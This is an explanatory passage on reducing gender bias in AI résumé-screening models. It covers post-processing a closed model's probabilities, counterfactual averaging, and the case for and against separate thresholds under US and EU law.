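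A developer can adjust a model's decisions without access to its internals. Xian and colleagues ask a closed model for the probability of each decision and the probability that the applicant belongs to each group, then train a small program to turn these probabilities into fairer decisions. This works even when the applicant's group is unknown, but the program still relies on the model's guess of the group.

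To treat groups alike, *CAFP* (2026) proposes that the model score each case under both values of an attribute such as gender, and that the operator use the average. If a résumé scores 62 with a man's name and 58 with a woman's, the applicant gets 60 regardless of gender. This doubles the number of model calls and can't correct for bias from details that appear in both versions, such as a career break.

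### The case for and against separate thresholds

The best argument for separate thresholds is that the same score can mean different things for different groups. If an agent scores every woman 3 points too low, a common threshold rejects women who are as qualified as some of the men it accepts. A threshold 3 points lower for women would correct the error. It would also work with a closed model, whatever the cause of the bias.

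An employer that uses separate thresholds for different groups needs to know each applicant's group and have good evidence that one group's scores are too low. If the scores are accurate, separate thresholds make the employer reject better-qualified people.

US law is a more immediate obstacle. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An agent's screening score could well count as such a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racially unequal results. To discard the exam lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that using it would make the city liable for discrimination. European law is slightly more permissive. In *Marschall* (1997),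 the EU's Court of Justice allowed a public employer to prefer equally qualified women where they were underrepresented, as long as it considered each man's individual circumstances.

It is therefore usually safer for an employer to correct the scoring for everyone before making decisions. For example, the agent that penalises career breaks interviews 39% of men and 36% of women because of that penalty. A lower threshold for women could close the gap, but some of the extra interviews might go to women without a career break, and men with one would still be at a disadvantage. If career breaks are irrelevant to the job, removing the penalty would raise the interview rate for both men and women to 40%, the rate for applicants without a break.
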